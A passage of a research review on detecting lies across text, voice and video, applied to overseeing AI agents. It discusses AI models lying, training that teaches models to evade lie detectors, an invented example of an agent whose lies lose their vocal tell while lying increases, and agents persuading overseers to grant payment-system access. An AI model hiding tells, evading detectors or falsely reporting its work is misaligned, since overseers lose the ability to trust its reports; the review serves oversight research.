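Putting the pooled figures into the equation gives .21 = .36 × .63 × .93. The largest shortfall is in R_Dec, the .36, which measures how well the cues predict lying. If judges weighted the cues perfectly, so that G rose from .93 to 1, accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. Perfect consistency would raise it to .33. In other fields studied with the lens model, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of .80. If lying were that predictable, the same judges would reach .47. Hartwig and Bond concluded that judges fail mainly because liars' behavior provides only weak cues to deception.

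Their figure for G is less certain than the others because they had no direct measurement of it. They instead divided accuracy by the other two terms, which works only if the errors are unrelated. They estimated that G could be between .73 and .86 if the errors were slightly correlated, as they are in other fields. Even at the lower figure, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about .27. Levine also objects that lens-model studies treat cues as independent when people respond to a speaker's whole demeanour. This objection applies more to the cue-by-cue comparisons than to the final equation, which uses statistical combinations of cues.

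If Hartwig and Bond are right, seeing a speaker's face should neither help nor hurt judges much, because the face contains few valid signs of deception and judges were not badly misled by it. This would explain why accuracy differs so little between channels that include the words.

### Motivation, preparation and the look of a liar

Supporters of leakage can reply that most laboratory lies are too trivial to produce strong emotion. Bond and DePaulo tested this using 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to succeed. Judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers were motivated (d = .17). This is a gain of between one and two percentage points if scores were spread as widely as Bond and DePaulo found elsewhere. A comparison between studies showed no such advantage, with accuracy of 53.9% for motivated speakers and 53.4% for the rest. The comparison within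 studies is better controlled, so motivation probably makes lies a little easier to detect, but not nearly enough to make them obvious.

Motivation more clearly affected whether judges believed the speakers. Judges watching silent video considered 54% of statements by unmotivated speakers truthful, but only 47% of those by motivated speakers. When judges only heard the speakers, motivation made no significant difference.

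Bond and DePaulo explain this with a stereotype. People imagine a liar as a tormented person who fidgets and cannot meet their eyes, and they tend to compare a speaker they can see with this image. Someone who fears being disbelieved may fit it whether or not they are lying, so an honest employee defending her job could lose credibility by appearing on camera. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Bond and DePaulo inferred it from the pattern of verdicts. Hartwig and Bond later found that gaze and fidgeting were only weakly related to verdicts, which suggests that any visual stereotype works through a more general impression of unease.

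Lies are slightly harder to detect when the liar has had time to prepare. In 15 studies that varied whether speakers had time to plan, judges were about one percentage point less accurate at separating lies from truths when speakers had prepared (d = −.14). Prepared speakers also seemed slightly more honest to the judges. Comparisons between studies gave mixed results. Liars usually have time to prepare when they type messages, but not when they speak in a live conversation that is later transcribed.

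### Detecting lies without demeanour

Levine doubts that better cues exist. According to his truth-default theory, honest and dishonest speakers have the same underlying goals. On this account, judges detect lies by comparing what someone says with the context and the facts, or by persuading the speaker to tell the truth, and demeanour does not help them.

He also objects that cue theories are hard to disprove. When an experiment finds no leaked emotion, a supporter can say that the stakes were too low, even if the only evidence for this is the missing emotion. Supporters of other cue theories can similarly say that the conversations were too short or the questions not demanding enough.

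Everyday experience gives Levine some support. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people described how they had discovered a lie. They rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved while lying. Most had learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

Hartwig and Bond are more hopeful about cues, provided that the questioner draws them out. They describe a mock theft in which both guilty and innocent participants had touched a briefcase. When interviewers began by revealing that they had found the person's fingerprints, everyone gave a plausible explanation, and judges could not tell who was lying. When interviewers kept the fingerprints secret and asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase, many guilty participants denied having been near it. The resulting cue was a contradiction between a statement and a known fact, the kind of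 evidence Levine recommends, and it would show up equally well in a typed interview.

Interviewers can make lying more demanding, but estimates of how much this helps vary widely. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that put accuracy at 71% with this approach, against 56% with standard interviews. Verschuere and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of 60%, which falls to 55% after correction for unpublished results.

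If cue theories are right, seeing and hearing a speaker should help most when the lie is serious, but if Levine is right, being able to ask questions and check the answers should matter more. The small effect of motivation favours Levine's position, although few experiments have involved lies with severe consequences.

### Judging by detail alone

Verschuere and colleagues tried a simpler way to improve judgement, telling people to rate how detailed a statement was and ignore everything else. In two of their nine studies, 338 people rated written alibis from students, half of whom had just pretended to steal an exam. One group rated how truthful each alibi was, using any cue they liked, and gave true and false alibis almost the same scores. The other groups rated either detail or how easily someone could verify the account, and gave true alibis much higher scores. When the researchers averaged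 the ratings for each alibi, they could classify 65% to 67% of the alibis correctly from the detail ratings, but only 50% to 52% from the truthfulness ratings.

This seems to conflict with Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that judges already use roughly the right cues. Part of the explanation is that the statements suited the method. Trained coders found that the true alibis contained more verifiable details than the false ones, by 0.69 standard deviations. In German interview transcripts from another of the studies, the gap in detail was 0.96, about three times the average in earlier research. All the statements described recent events that an honest person could easily remember. Detail would be less useful for judging an opinion or a promise, and a liar who knew the rule could add more detail. Even so, people judging freely failed to use a strong cue that was available to them, so a lack of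 cues cannot be the whole problem.

The method also worked outside text. In one study, four interviewers questioned 44 people in person, rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10, and called it true if it scored 6 or more. They were right 79% of the time, though no comparison group judged the same interviews without the method.

In two other studies by Verschuere and colleagues, people who rated only detail did better than people who rated detail and three other cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Those who used detail alone again did better, though by less, when they had a fixed rule for turning the rating into a verdict. Without that rule, they did slightly worse than those who used four cues.

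Lob and colleagues tested whether seeing the speaker interferes with the detail rule. They gave 109 people either videos or transcripts of the same 12 statements. The rule improved accuracy overall. Readers were right 58% of the time and viewers 55%, a gap too small to show a real difference. In a second experiment, 88 students watched video clips. In one set, liars and honest speakers looked away equally often. In the other, honest speakers looked away 80% of the time and liars only 29%, although most people expect liars to look away more.

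| Experiment | Detail alone | Comparison group | What the comparison group used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, no fixed rule | 58.9% | 54.3% | Four cues |
| Verschuere and colleagues, fixed rule | 66.4% | 59.1% | Four cues |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, no fixed rule | 62.4% | 64.2% | Four cues |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, fixed rule | 67.0% | 64.2% | Four cues |
| Lob and colleagues, transcripts and videos together | 60.9% | 52.6% | Any cue |
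| Lob and colleagues, videos with equal gaze | 83.5% | 57.1% | Any cue |
| Lob and colleagues, videos with misleading gaze | 59.5% | 56.8% | Any cue |

Lob and colleagues concluded that misleading gaze had removed the rule's advantage, and a third experiment with 144 people again found that the rule was not fully immune to it. But the two sets of videos also differed in how much detail separated honest speakers from liars. The original interviewers had rated the honest speakers 4 points higher for detail in the equal-gaze set, and only 2 points higher in the misleading set. The rule therefore had a smaller difference to detect in the misleading set, regardless of gaze. People judging freely did almost equally well with both sets, which is surprising if gaze strongly influences viewers. Giving transcripts of both sets to another group would show how much of the drop came from seeing the speakers.

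### How much signal the words hold

Computer programs trained to classify statements as true or false offer another estimate of how much the words reveal. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this work and pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers that used only text. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies. When trained people code the content of statements by hand, accuracy is about 70%, so Loconte and colleagues suggest that lie detection from words has a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

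Several features of the research may have inflated the average. About two-fifths of the reports used fake reviews. In the most widely reused collections, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fakes from paid crowdworkers, so a classifier could succeed by telling the two sources apart. Accuracy was nearly five points lower when researchers tested a classifier on a separate dataset, and some classifiers did no better than chance on a new topic. Only 12% of reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. For offline experiments, which most resemble the studies of human judges, Loconte and colleagues estimated 62% accuracy, with a margin of error from 45% to 76%.

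The ceiling may also not be permanent. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review does not cover the latest AI models. The large language models it does cover scored about a point below simple statistical methods, but researchers had mostly prompted them without training them for the task. Smaller language models trained on examples of lies scored a few points above the simple methods.

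Even 62% is three times as far above chance as the 54% that unaided people achieve, so the words seem to hold information that people do not use, as the experiments on detail also suggest. Hartwig and Bond's figures could not fully capture that information because they covered only the cues researchers had chosen to measure, whereas a classifier can use patterns of wording nobody had thought to look for. Passing this information on to people is difficult. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which people made an accurate classifier's results worse by overruling it, and others in which people trusted a classifier too much.

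It is unclear whether sound or video would raise a classifier's accuracy. Loconte and colleagues excluded systems that analyse voices, faces or bodies, and used only the text results from systems that combined these with words. Hartwig and Bond's R_Dec allows a rough comparison because it draws on studies of both words and demeanour. A correlation of .36 corresponds to about 65% accuracy when half the statements are lies, which is within the range for words alone. This gives no sign of a large benefit from demeanour, but the speakers and methods differ too much to rule out a moderate one. A better test would train classifiers on the same statements with and without sound and video, then compare them on speakers who were not in the training data.

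## Which of these causes remain when the speaker is an AI

When a person lies, any signs in the voice and face come from a body and mind reacting to the lie. An AI's voice and face come from software. The argument for restricting overseers to text starts from this difference:

1. A person's demeanour can reveal a lie because it is partly involuntary.
2. An AI's voice and face are outputs that software generates.
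3. Nothing ties those outputs to whether the AI is lying.
4. They therefore give an overseer no evidence of lying beyond what is in the words.
5. People still react to them as they would to a human voice and face.
6. So overseers judge better from text alone.

This could be true even though the channel makes little difference with human liars. In the lens-model example, the manager who relied equally on detail, pitch and gaze was no more accurate from video than from a transcript (.24 for both). Suppose she supervises an AI agent with an avatar whose pitch is as uninformative as its gaze. If she still relies equally on all three cues, her accuracy from video falls to .40 × .60 × .58 = .14, while her accuracy from the transcript stays at .24. This result holds only if the AI's voice is in fact uninformative and she keeps treating it like a person's.

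### Which human causes carry over

Emotion is the cause that most clearly disappears when the speaker is an AI. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that questioning people works, to the extent that it does, because lying tends to make them stressed. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) notes that language models don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from lying. A model might therefore keep defending a false claim under pressure that would make a person give in.

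Mental effort may have a counterpart in AI systems. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports surges in this reasoning when researchers prompt models to answer untruthfully. More reasoning takes more time, so an overseer might notice a longer pause in typed chat as well as in speech.

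An AI's pause before replying would be hard to interpret, though. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded 200 video conversations between people and AI avatars. The avatars took 3.79 seconds on average to start replying, compared with about a quarter of a second between people speaking English. Individual delays ranged from 0.01 to 36.58 seconds. These delays included the time needed to transcribe the person's speech, generate a reply and synthesise the voice, so a long pause could have causes unrelated to lying.

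*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes how rapid questioning exposes human liars. This would probably fail against a language model, which can invent details much more easily than a person and write false ones about as fast as true ones. The model's details can still contradict one another or the record, but someone reading only a transcript can see those contradictions too.

### How software produces a voice and a face

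In many spoken AI systems, one program turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. An avatar adds a program that animates a face to match. Barrington and colleagues built their avatars from separate parts, with words from language models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, voices from ElevenLabs, Cartesia or HeyGen, and faces from Tavus or HeyGen. They randomised the combinations, matching only the gender of voice and face within each supplier's range, which produced 143 combinations.

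Suppose a synthesiser receives only the text and some fixed settings, such as speed, and any other variation in the sound is random. Then:

P(lie | text, voice) = P(lie | text)

Someone who has taken full account of the text therefore learns nothing more about lying from the voice. But overseers may skim, and the voice may then draw their attention to a cue already in the text. For example, if the agent writes "I believe I covered everything", the synthesiser may read the sentence hesitantly, and an overseer who would have missed the wording may notice the hesitation.

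A synthetic voice can also hesitate because someone chose that setting, in which case a nervous pause is evidence about the settings. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) had people and synthetic voices deliver identical scam scripts, and varied the urgency, pauses and stumbles in the synthetic speech.

Synthesisers also have to add much that the text doesn't specify, such as which words to stress. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, measured this by having programs assign each word in audiobook recordings one of three levels of emphasis. The best program using text was right 68.8% of the time, and the best one using the recordings was right 84.7% of the time. Two people reading the same passage gave a word the same level in only 63.8% of cases. When a person says "I read *all* the files", the stress may show what they mean,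 but in a simple pipeline the synthesiser sets the stress without access to what the agent did.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note that developers now use language models to choose which words a speech synthesiser should stress. If the same model writes both the reply and the stress instructions, the instructions could differ between lies and truths. An ordinary transcript would omit them, but a developer could display them beside the words.

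### Speech from a single model

Other systems have no separate synthesiser. A single model both takes in and generates sound, typically by predicting short units of audio much as a text model predicts pieces of words. The formula above doesn't apply because the same internal state shapes both the words and the tone. If lying changes that state, it could change the tone too.

Lying does seem to be detectable in the internal states of text-based systems. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) finds that, well before an AI agent acts, its internal states differ depending on whether it will behave honestly or deceptively. Altering those states also made the agents behave more honestly. This difference would help someone listening to a speech model only if it affected the sound of the speech, was large enough to hear, and stayed similar from one lie to the next.

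Each step is open to doubt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises the question of whether models have any consistent internal mechanism for lying. Information inside a model also doesn't always reach its output. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on one language model's internal states, and it predicted emphasis correctly 66.7% of the time. The model itself was right 58.6% of the time when asked, or 62.0% with 500 examples.

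No published experiment appears to have tested whether a speech model's tone changes when it lies. The claim that an AI's voice is unrelated to its honesty therefore remains unproven for models that generate speech directly, though it holds for simple pipelines. Even if such a model's voice did change when it lied, overseers might listen for signs of human nervousness and miss the actual change, such as a slightly faster pace. Software trained on recordings of that model would be more likely to detect it.

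### What training does to a tell

A tell that overseers can notice may disappear if the model is trained on their judgments. Jones and Bergen warn that rewarding a model for output that people find convincing could teach it to exploit weaknesses in their vigilance. A lie with a noticeable tell convinces fewer people, so this training favours the same lie without the tell.

In an invented example, an AI agent gives 1,000 spoken reports, of which 100 are lies. Its voice speeds up in 30 of the lies and in none of the honest reports. Overseers notice the faster speech half the time and reject those reports. After each round, training makes each kind of report more or less common in proportion to how well overseers received it. If s is the share of lies that have the tell, its value after the next round is:

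s_new = 0.5s / (0.5s + 1 − s)

The total number of lies depends on how much overseers reward lies they don't notice. The middle column shows the results if they reward such lies as much as honest reports. The last column shows the results if they reward such lies a fifth more, because an agent that falsely claims to have read everything seems to have done better work.

| Rounds of training | Lies that have the tell | Lies per 1,000 reports, equal reward | Lies per 1,000 reports, extra reward |
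|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 18% | 86 | 102 |
| 2 | 10% | 79 | 110 |
| 3 | 5% | 76 | 124 |
| 5 | 1% | 73 | 164 |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 72 | 325 |

With equal rewards, training removes the lies told in faster speech and leaves the others. With extra rewards, lying more than triples, but the agent no longer speaks faster when it lies. In both cases, an overseer who listened for faster speech would wrongly conclude that the agent had almost stopped lying.

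The example assumes that the agent can tell the same lie without speeding up, that no other check catches it, and that no new tell replaces the old one. If the agent couldn't lie without speeding up, it could escape the penalty only by lying less. The example also assumes that overseers hear the voice. If they judged only transcripts, they wouldn't penalise the faster speech directly, so that tell might survive. But they would still penalise any tell they noticed in the wording.

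In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran a related experiment on small text models. Instead of an overseer looking for tells, they used an automatic lie detector that read a model's internal states. Simulated raters preferred lies to the truth unless the detector flagged them, with an undetected lie scoring 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. A liar caught 30% of the time would average 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points, slightly more than an honest model's 1. Lying scores worse than honesty on average once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

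The results depended on the training method. When models tried out new answers during training, some learned to evade the detector and lied in more than 85% of their answers. Models trained this way became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if training strongly penalised departures from an honest reference model. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Pressure on tells can therefore teach models to evade detection, but it can also make them honest. Evasion is more likely when the detector is weak, and unaided people are weak detectors, at least of human lies.

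### Human liars behind avatars

*Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) tested how much a real face matters by replacing it, in two experiments with 2,000 people in total. All the liars were human. The recordings came from an existing collection in which 80 people each told a true and a false story about someone they knew.

The researchers used the video tools in Microsoft Teams to make two altered versions of each recording. One had smoother skin, different lighting and a virtual background. The other replaced the speaker with an animated avatar designed to resemble them. Each participant watched six clips of about 40 seconds, half of them lies, and could earn a $2 bonus by judging at least five correctly. In the first experiment, each participant saw all six clips in the same format. In the second, each saw two clips in each of the three formats. The table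 gives trust and confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Original video | Retouched video | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one format | 52.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Accuracy, mixed formats | 54.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| Trust, one format | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Trust, mixed formats | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Confidence, one format | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Confidence, mixed formats | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

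None of the differences in accuracy was significant, and people believed the avatars about as often as the filmed speakers. But they trusted the avatars less in both experiments, most clearly in the mixed one, where they also saw real faces. In that experiment, but not the other, they were also less confident in their verdicts about avatars.

People also said they used different cues when judging avatars. The share who named gaze as an influence on their last verdict fell from 42% with the original videos to 17% with avatars, while tone of voice rose from 20% to 42% and the consistency of the story from 16% to 29%. Switching from a useless cue like gaze to the words might have made them more accurate, but they had no way to check stories about strangers.

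Navajas Fernández and colleagues take the unchanged accuracy as evidence against cue theories. The result fits the very small effect of the picture in Bond and DePaulo's review, but the experiments could not reliably detect a change of one or two points. Averaged over both experiments, accuracy was about half a point higher with avatars, with a margin of error of roughly two points. That margin is large given that viewers were only about three points more accurate than guessing.

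The results also apply only partly to AI speakers. Human liars still supplied both the words and the voice, and the voice could have carried tells. Trust may also have fallen for a reason specific to people. One participant wrote that people use avatars to hide and avoid responsibility, but an overseer knows that nobody is hiding behind an AI's avatar.

The drop in confidence may not be bad. People were right about 53% of the time but rated themselves between moderately and very confident, so the drop brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. An overseer would benefit more if confidence fell mainly for wrong verdicts, but average scores can't show whether it did.

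### People judging lies told by AI

No published experiment appears to have compared how well people detect an AI's lies in text with how well they detect them in voice or video. The closest available evidence comes from *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a game run for three days at an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two copies of the language model GPT-4.1 about an incident such as a hacked email account, with up to four questions for each copy. The researchers told one copy to be truthful and allowed the other to lie. They told both that the player would permanently shut off whichever one seemed guilty.

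Players picked the liar in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%. When a judge must choose between two speakers, d′ is √2 times z(accuracy), which gives 0.24 here. That happens to equal the average for human liars in Bond and DePaulo's review, although questioning two suspects is a different task from judging one short statement.

An AI's lies can contain signs in the text that people fail to use. The liar hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful copy, and asked the player questions three times as often. A simple statistical classifier using hedging, questions, answer length and ellipses picked the liar 75.6% of the time. Even choosing the copy that used fewer words worked 60.8% of the time. The classifier had the advantage of training on hundreds of games with known answers. These signs may also be specific to GPT-4.1 or to the role the researchers gave it.

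The game could also read the answers aloud, but Candussio and colleagues did not compare players who heard them with players who only read them. Each copy's voice depended on whether it was first or second on the screen, and the game chose at random which copy would lie, so any sign of lying in the sound had to come from the words. Randomly turning the sound on or off would show whether hearing those words makes the hedging easier to notice or distracts people from it.

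Most research on robots and animated characters has addressed other questions. Endrass, Haering and colleagues (2014), in *Simulating Deceptive Cues of Joy in Humanoid Robots*, observe that a robot could in principle lie without showing any sign in its face or body. They programmed such signs into a robot and asked 96 people to rate how happy it looked. People rated two of three lopsided smiles as less happy than an even smile. Removing movement around the eyes or mixing the smile with anger or surprise made no difference to the ratings.

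Rehm and André (2005), in *Catch Me If You Can*, built facial signs of lying into a talking head that presented films and a character that played a dice game. According to Endrass and colleagues' summary, even subtle signs could worsen people's impression of the character. Both studies suggest that people react to a machine's expressions somewhat as they would to a person's. They don't show that people can detect a machine's lies, because the designers decided which expressions would accompany which statements. Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, describes a survey of attitudes towards robots' lies. People accepted a lie told to spare someone pain but not a lie about the robot's own abilities.

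### More output to keep consistent

A person lying on video has to keep words, voice and expression consistent, which is an argument for giving people more than text. The argument doesn't apply to an AI pipeline, because it generates the voice and face from the words. If the lips are out of sync with the sound, the animation is faulty, and it would be equally faulty during an honest report.

The reply is stronger when the extra output has content of its own. If an agent shares its screen while claiming to have read forty files, the overseer may see that it never opened fifteen of them. Live questions also give the overseer more statements to compare with one another and with the record. In the festival game, players who used all eight questions were right only 56.4% of the time. But players chose when to stop, so those who found a game difficult may have asked more questions. The incidents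 were also fictional, so players had no file log or other record to check the answers against.

Live conversation could also leave an AI less time to prepare. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that current models need long written reasoning to carry out complicated deceptive plans. A system that had to answer within a quarter of a second would have little time for such reasoning. The avatars that Barrington and colleagues recorded took far longer to answer, and a developer could impose the same time limit on typed chat. Quick follow-up questions may therefore help an overseer whether or not the AI has a voice or a face.

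## How voice and face change trust and persuasion

Even an overseer who is good at detecting lies may approve a bad request, such as an AI agent's request for access to a payment system, if the agent argues for it without saying anything false.

A voice or a face can make an agent's case more persuasive without adding any evidence. If an agent gives the same four reasons for granting access through an avatar and through a chat window, any difference in how often overseers agree comes from the delivery. Psychologists have studied this effect with human speakers for half a century, and recent experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade people.

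### Attention to the speaker

Research on persuasion distinguishes systematic processing, in which people examine a message's arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they use a simple rule such as "people I like are usually right". People can do both at once, but using the rule takes less effort. Chaiken (1980) found that a communicator's likeability swayed people who had little stake in the issue, while the number of arguments swayed people who cared about it. An overseer handling the hundredth routine approval of the day may be more like the people with little stake.

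Audio and video might encourage people to judge a message by how much they like the speaker, because they give people more of the speaker to notice than print does. Chaiken and Eagly tested this in 1983 by presenting a message in print, on audiotape or on videotape, from a speaker who seemed either likeable or unlikeable. *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (Skalski and Tamborini, 2005) reports that the likeable speaker was more persuasive on audiotape and videotape than in print, while the unlikeable speaker was more persuasive in print. Chaiken and Eagly concluded that sound and video made the speaker more noticeable, though they did not measure this directly.

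Accounts of the experiment differ on whether a voice is enough to produce the effect. Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in the textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, group audio with print and say that only video favoured the likeable speaker. *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics* supports the view that a voice can matter. In that study, female students learned something good or bad about the source of a mobile phone advertisement, then heard or read the advertisement. The source's likeability counted for more when they heard it, and the source's expertise counted for more when they read it. Readers still considered the source, but they relied on a trait more relevant to whether the source was right.

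Skalski and Tamborini studied what people think about while they watch a speaker. They gave 152 students a speech of about 700 words, with five arguments for moving their university to a three-term year. The students first read an interview in which the speaker either praised or criticised the university. They then read the speech or watched it on a 10-, 20- or 50-inch screen, and listed their thoughts about it.

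Video and larger screens drew more attention to the speaker, whether or not the students liked him. With the disliked speaker, they also strengthened the feeling that he was in the room, and students who felt this had fewer favourable thoughts about his arguments. Students who felt the liked speaker was in the room had more favourable thoughts about the same arguments. Liking the speaker therefore seems to have affected how students judged the arguments, as well as giving them a reason to skip the arguments.

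But students found the liked speaker less pleasing as the format became more vivid, with his ratings falling from 9.85 out of 15 in print to 7.47 on the largest screen. One student complained about the bags under his eyes. Multiplying the coefficients along the significant paths in Skalski and Tamborini's model suggests that the extra attention slightly reduced agreement with him. Each combination of speaker and format had only 19 students, so this is weak evidence against Chaiken and Eagly's result, but it does show how seeing more of someone can make people like them less.

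An AI developer has more control than a human speaker over what people see and hear. The developer can remove the bags under an avatar's eyes and test hundreds of faces and voices to find the ones people like best. But current avatars may still put people off. In experiments by Navajas Fernández and colleagues, people trusted a human speaker less when an avatar replaced the speaker's face.

### Reading at one's own pace

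Readers can stop, go back and compare paragraphs, but listeners have to keep up. Stiff and Mongeau describe a 1976 experiment in which Chaiken and Eagly wrote an easy and a difficult version of the same message. People understood the easy version equally well in writing, audio and video, but found it most persuasive on video. They understood the difficult version best, and found it most persuasive, in writing.

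Text can therefore increase persuasion, but here it did so by helping people understand the argument, and an overseer should be open to that kind of influence. Better understanding should also make flaws in the argument easier to find, although Chaiken and Eagly didn't test this, since they varied how difficult the message was but not whether its reasoning was sound.

The effect of voice also depends on the kind of message. Stiff and Mongeau cite a 2008 study by Braverman in which informational messages persuaded people more in writing, while personal testimonials persuaded them more in sound, where the voice could convey emotion. An agent's account of its security checks is mostly information. If the agent adds that it has worked hard and would hate to let the team down, a voice would probably strengthen that part the most.

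However, text does not suit every reader. Grabe, Kamhawi and Yegiyan (2009), also cited by Stiff and Mongeau, found that people with advanced degrees remembered written news better than television news, while people with no more than a high-school education remembered television news better. An engineer reviewing code is likely to benefit from reading, but the benefit is less certain for the much broader range of people who rate chatbot answers for a living.

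Stiff and Mongeau conclude that no channel is more persuasive overall. Which channel persuades more depends on whether people like the speaker and how hard the message is to follow.

### How much video adds

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) made a much larger comparison, again with messages from people, in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. They assigned each of 7,609 Americans a selection from 48 political adverts and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the participant watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important images, or saw nothing.

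Wittenberg and colleagues asked people whether they believed an event had happened and, separately, whether they agreed with the message. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, they asked whether Sanders had really called for free tuition at public colleges, and whether tuition should be free. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Political adverts | COVID-19 clips |
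|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video against text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video against text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share the message, video against text | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more, video against text | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with the message, text against no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video made people more confident than a transcript did that an event was real, but it changed their opinions only slightly more. Across all 72 clips, the largest effect of video on opinions was smaller than its smallest effect on confidence that the event was real.

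This persuasive advantage, a tenth of a standard deviation, is "minimal" as a change in opinion. But it is about as large as the effect of reading the message instead of seeing nothing, so watching the video had roughly twice the effect of reading it.

Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that they overestimated video's advantage over text, because they used transcripts, which are awkward to read, and a proper article might have been more persuasive. An AI system can write for readers from the start, so video's advantage over its text may be even smaller.

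### Strong persuasion through text

An AI can change people's minds through text alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, all in typed chat. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

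The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group, while the AI systems shifted them by 13.9 points. No individual human's estimated effect was reliably higher than the AI systems' effect.

The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

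Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as debaters who had trained for about eight hours against the unrestricted AI.

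The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in each conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. This may be because each claim adds a little, or because a longer list is more likely to include an argument that works on a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be another simple rule of the kind Chaiken studied.

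The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply that the trained debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they persuaded people as well as the restricted AI did with 12. The limits changed both the length and speed of the replies, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = .05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants were reading and could go back over any claim, but they had little success telling false claims from true ones.

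The AI also did not need a voice to seem friendly. In the charity experiment, people found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. Seeming human did not explain its persuasiveness either. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed and shortened its replies, people rated it as more human-like, but it persuaded them less.

The effects faded, and the AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading would do little to protect an overseer, who may approve a request within minutes of reading it.

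### When persuasion reaches people

An AI can persuade people about a subject only if the subject comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in everyday life for eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

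Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The chatbot had an optional voice mode, but Velez and colleagues did not test whether people who used it were easier to persuade.

Covert persuasion was weak partly because the topic never came up for four in ten people. When it did, the chatbot could spend only a few sentences on it without being obvious. Even so, people rated the persuading chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

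An overseer's position is closer to the open conversation. When an agent asks for access to the payment system, it already has the overseer's attention, and the request is the subject under discussion. Most chatbot users were protected because openings were scarce, but that scarcity would help the overseer only if the agent tried to influence a decision unrelated to their usual conversations.

### What a voice might add to an AI's case

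AI systems can also persuade people through speech. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing (2026)* reports an experiment in which 24 people talked with a language model for four turns and heard its replies in a synthetic voice. They changed their opinions more than people in control conversations, as did two groups who used text. But the audio group could also read a transcript as they talked, and the reported tests compare each group with the control group, not the audio group with the text groups.

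Speaking could make an AI less persuasive by slowing it down. The speech in Skalski and Tamborini's experiment was delivered at about 140 words a minute. At that speed, six of the 294-word replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would take more than 12 minutes to hear, almost as long as the whole 14-minute typed conversation. If a spoken conversation lasted the same time and the person talked for half of it, the AI could say little more than half as many words as it did in text.

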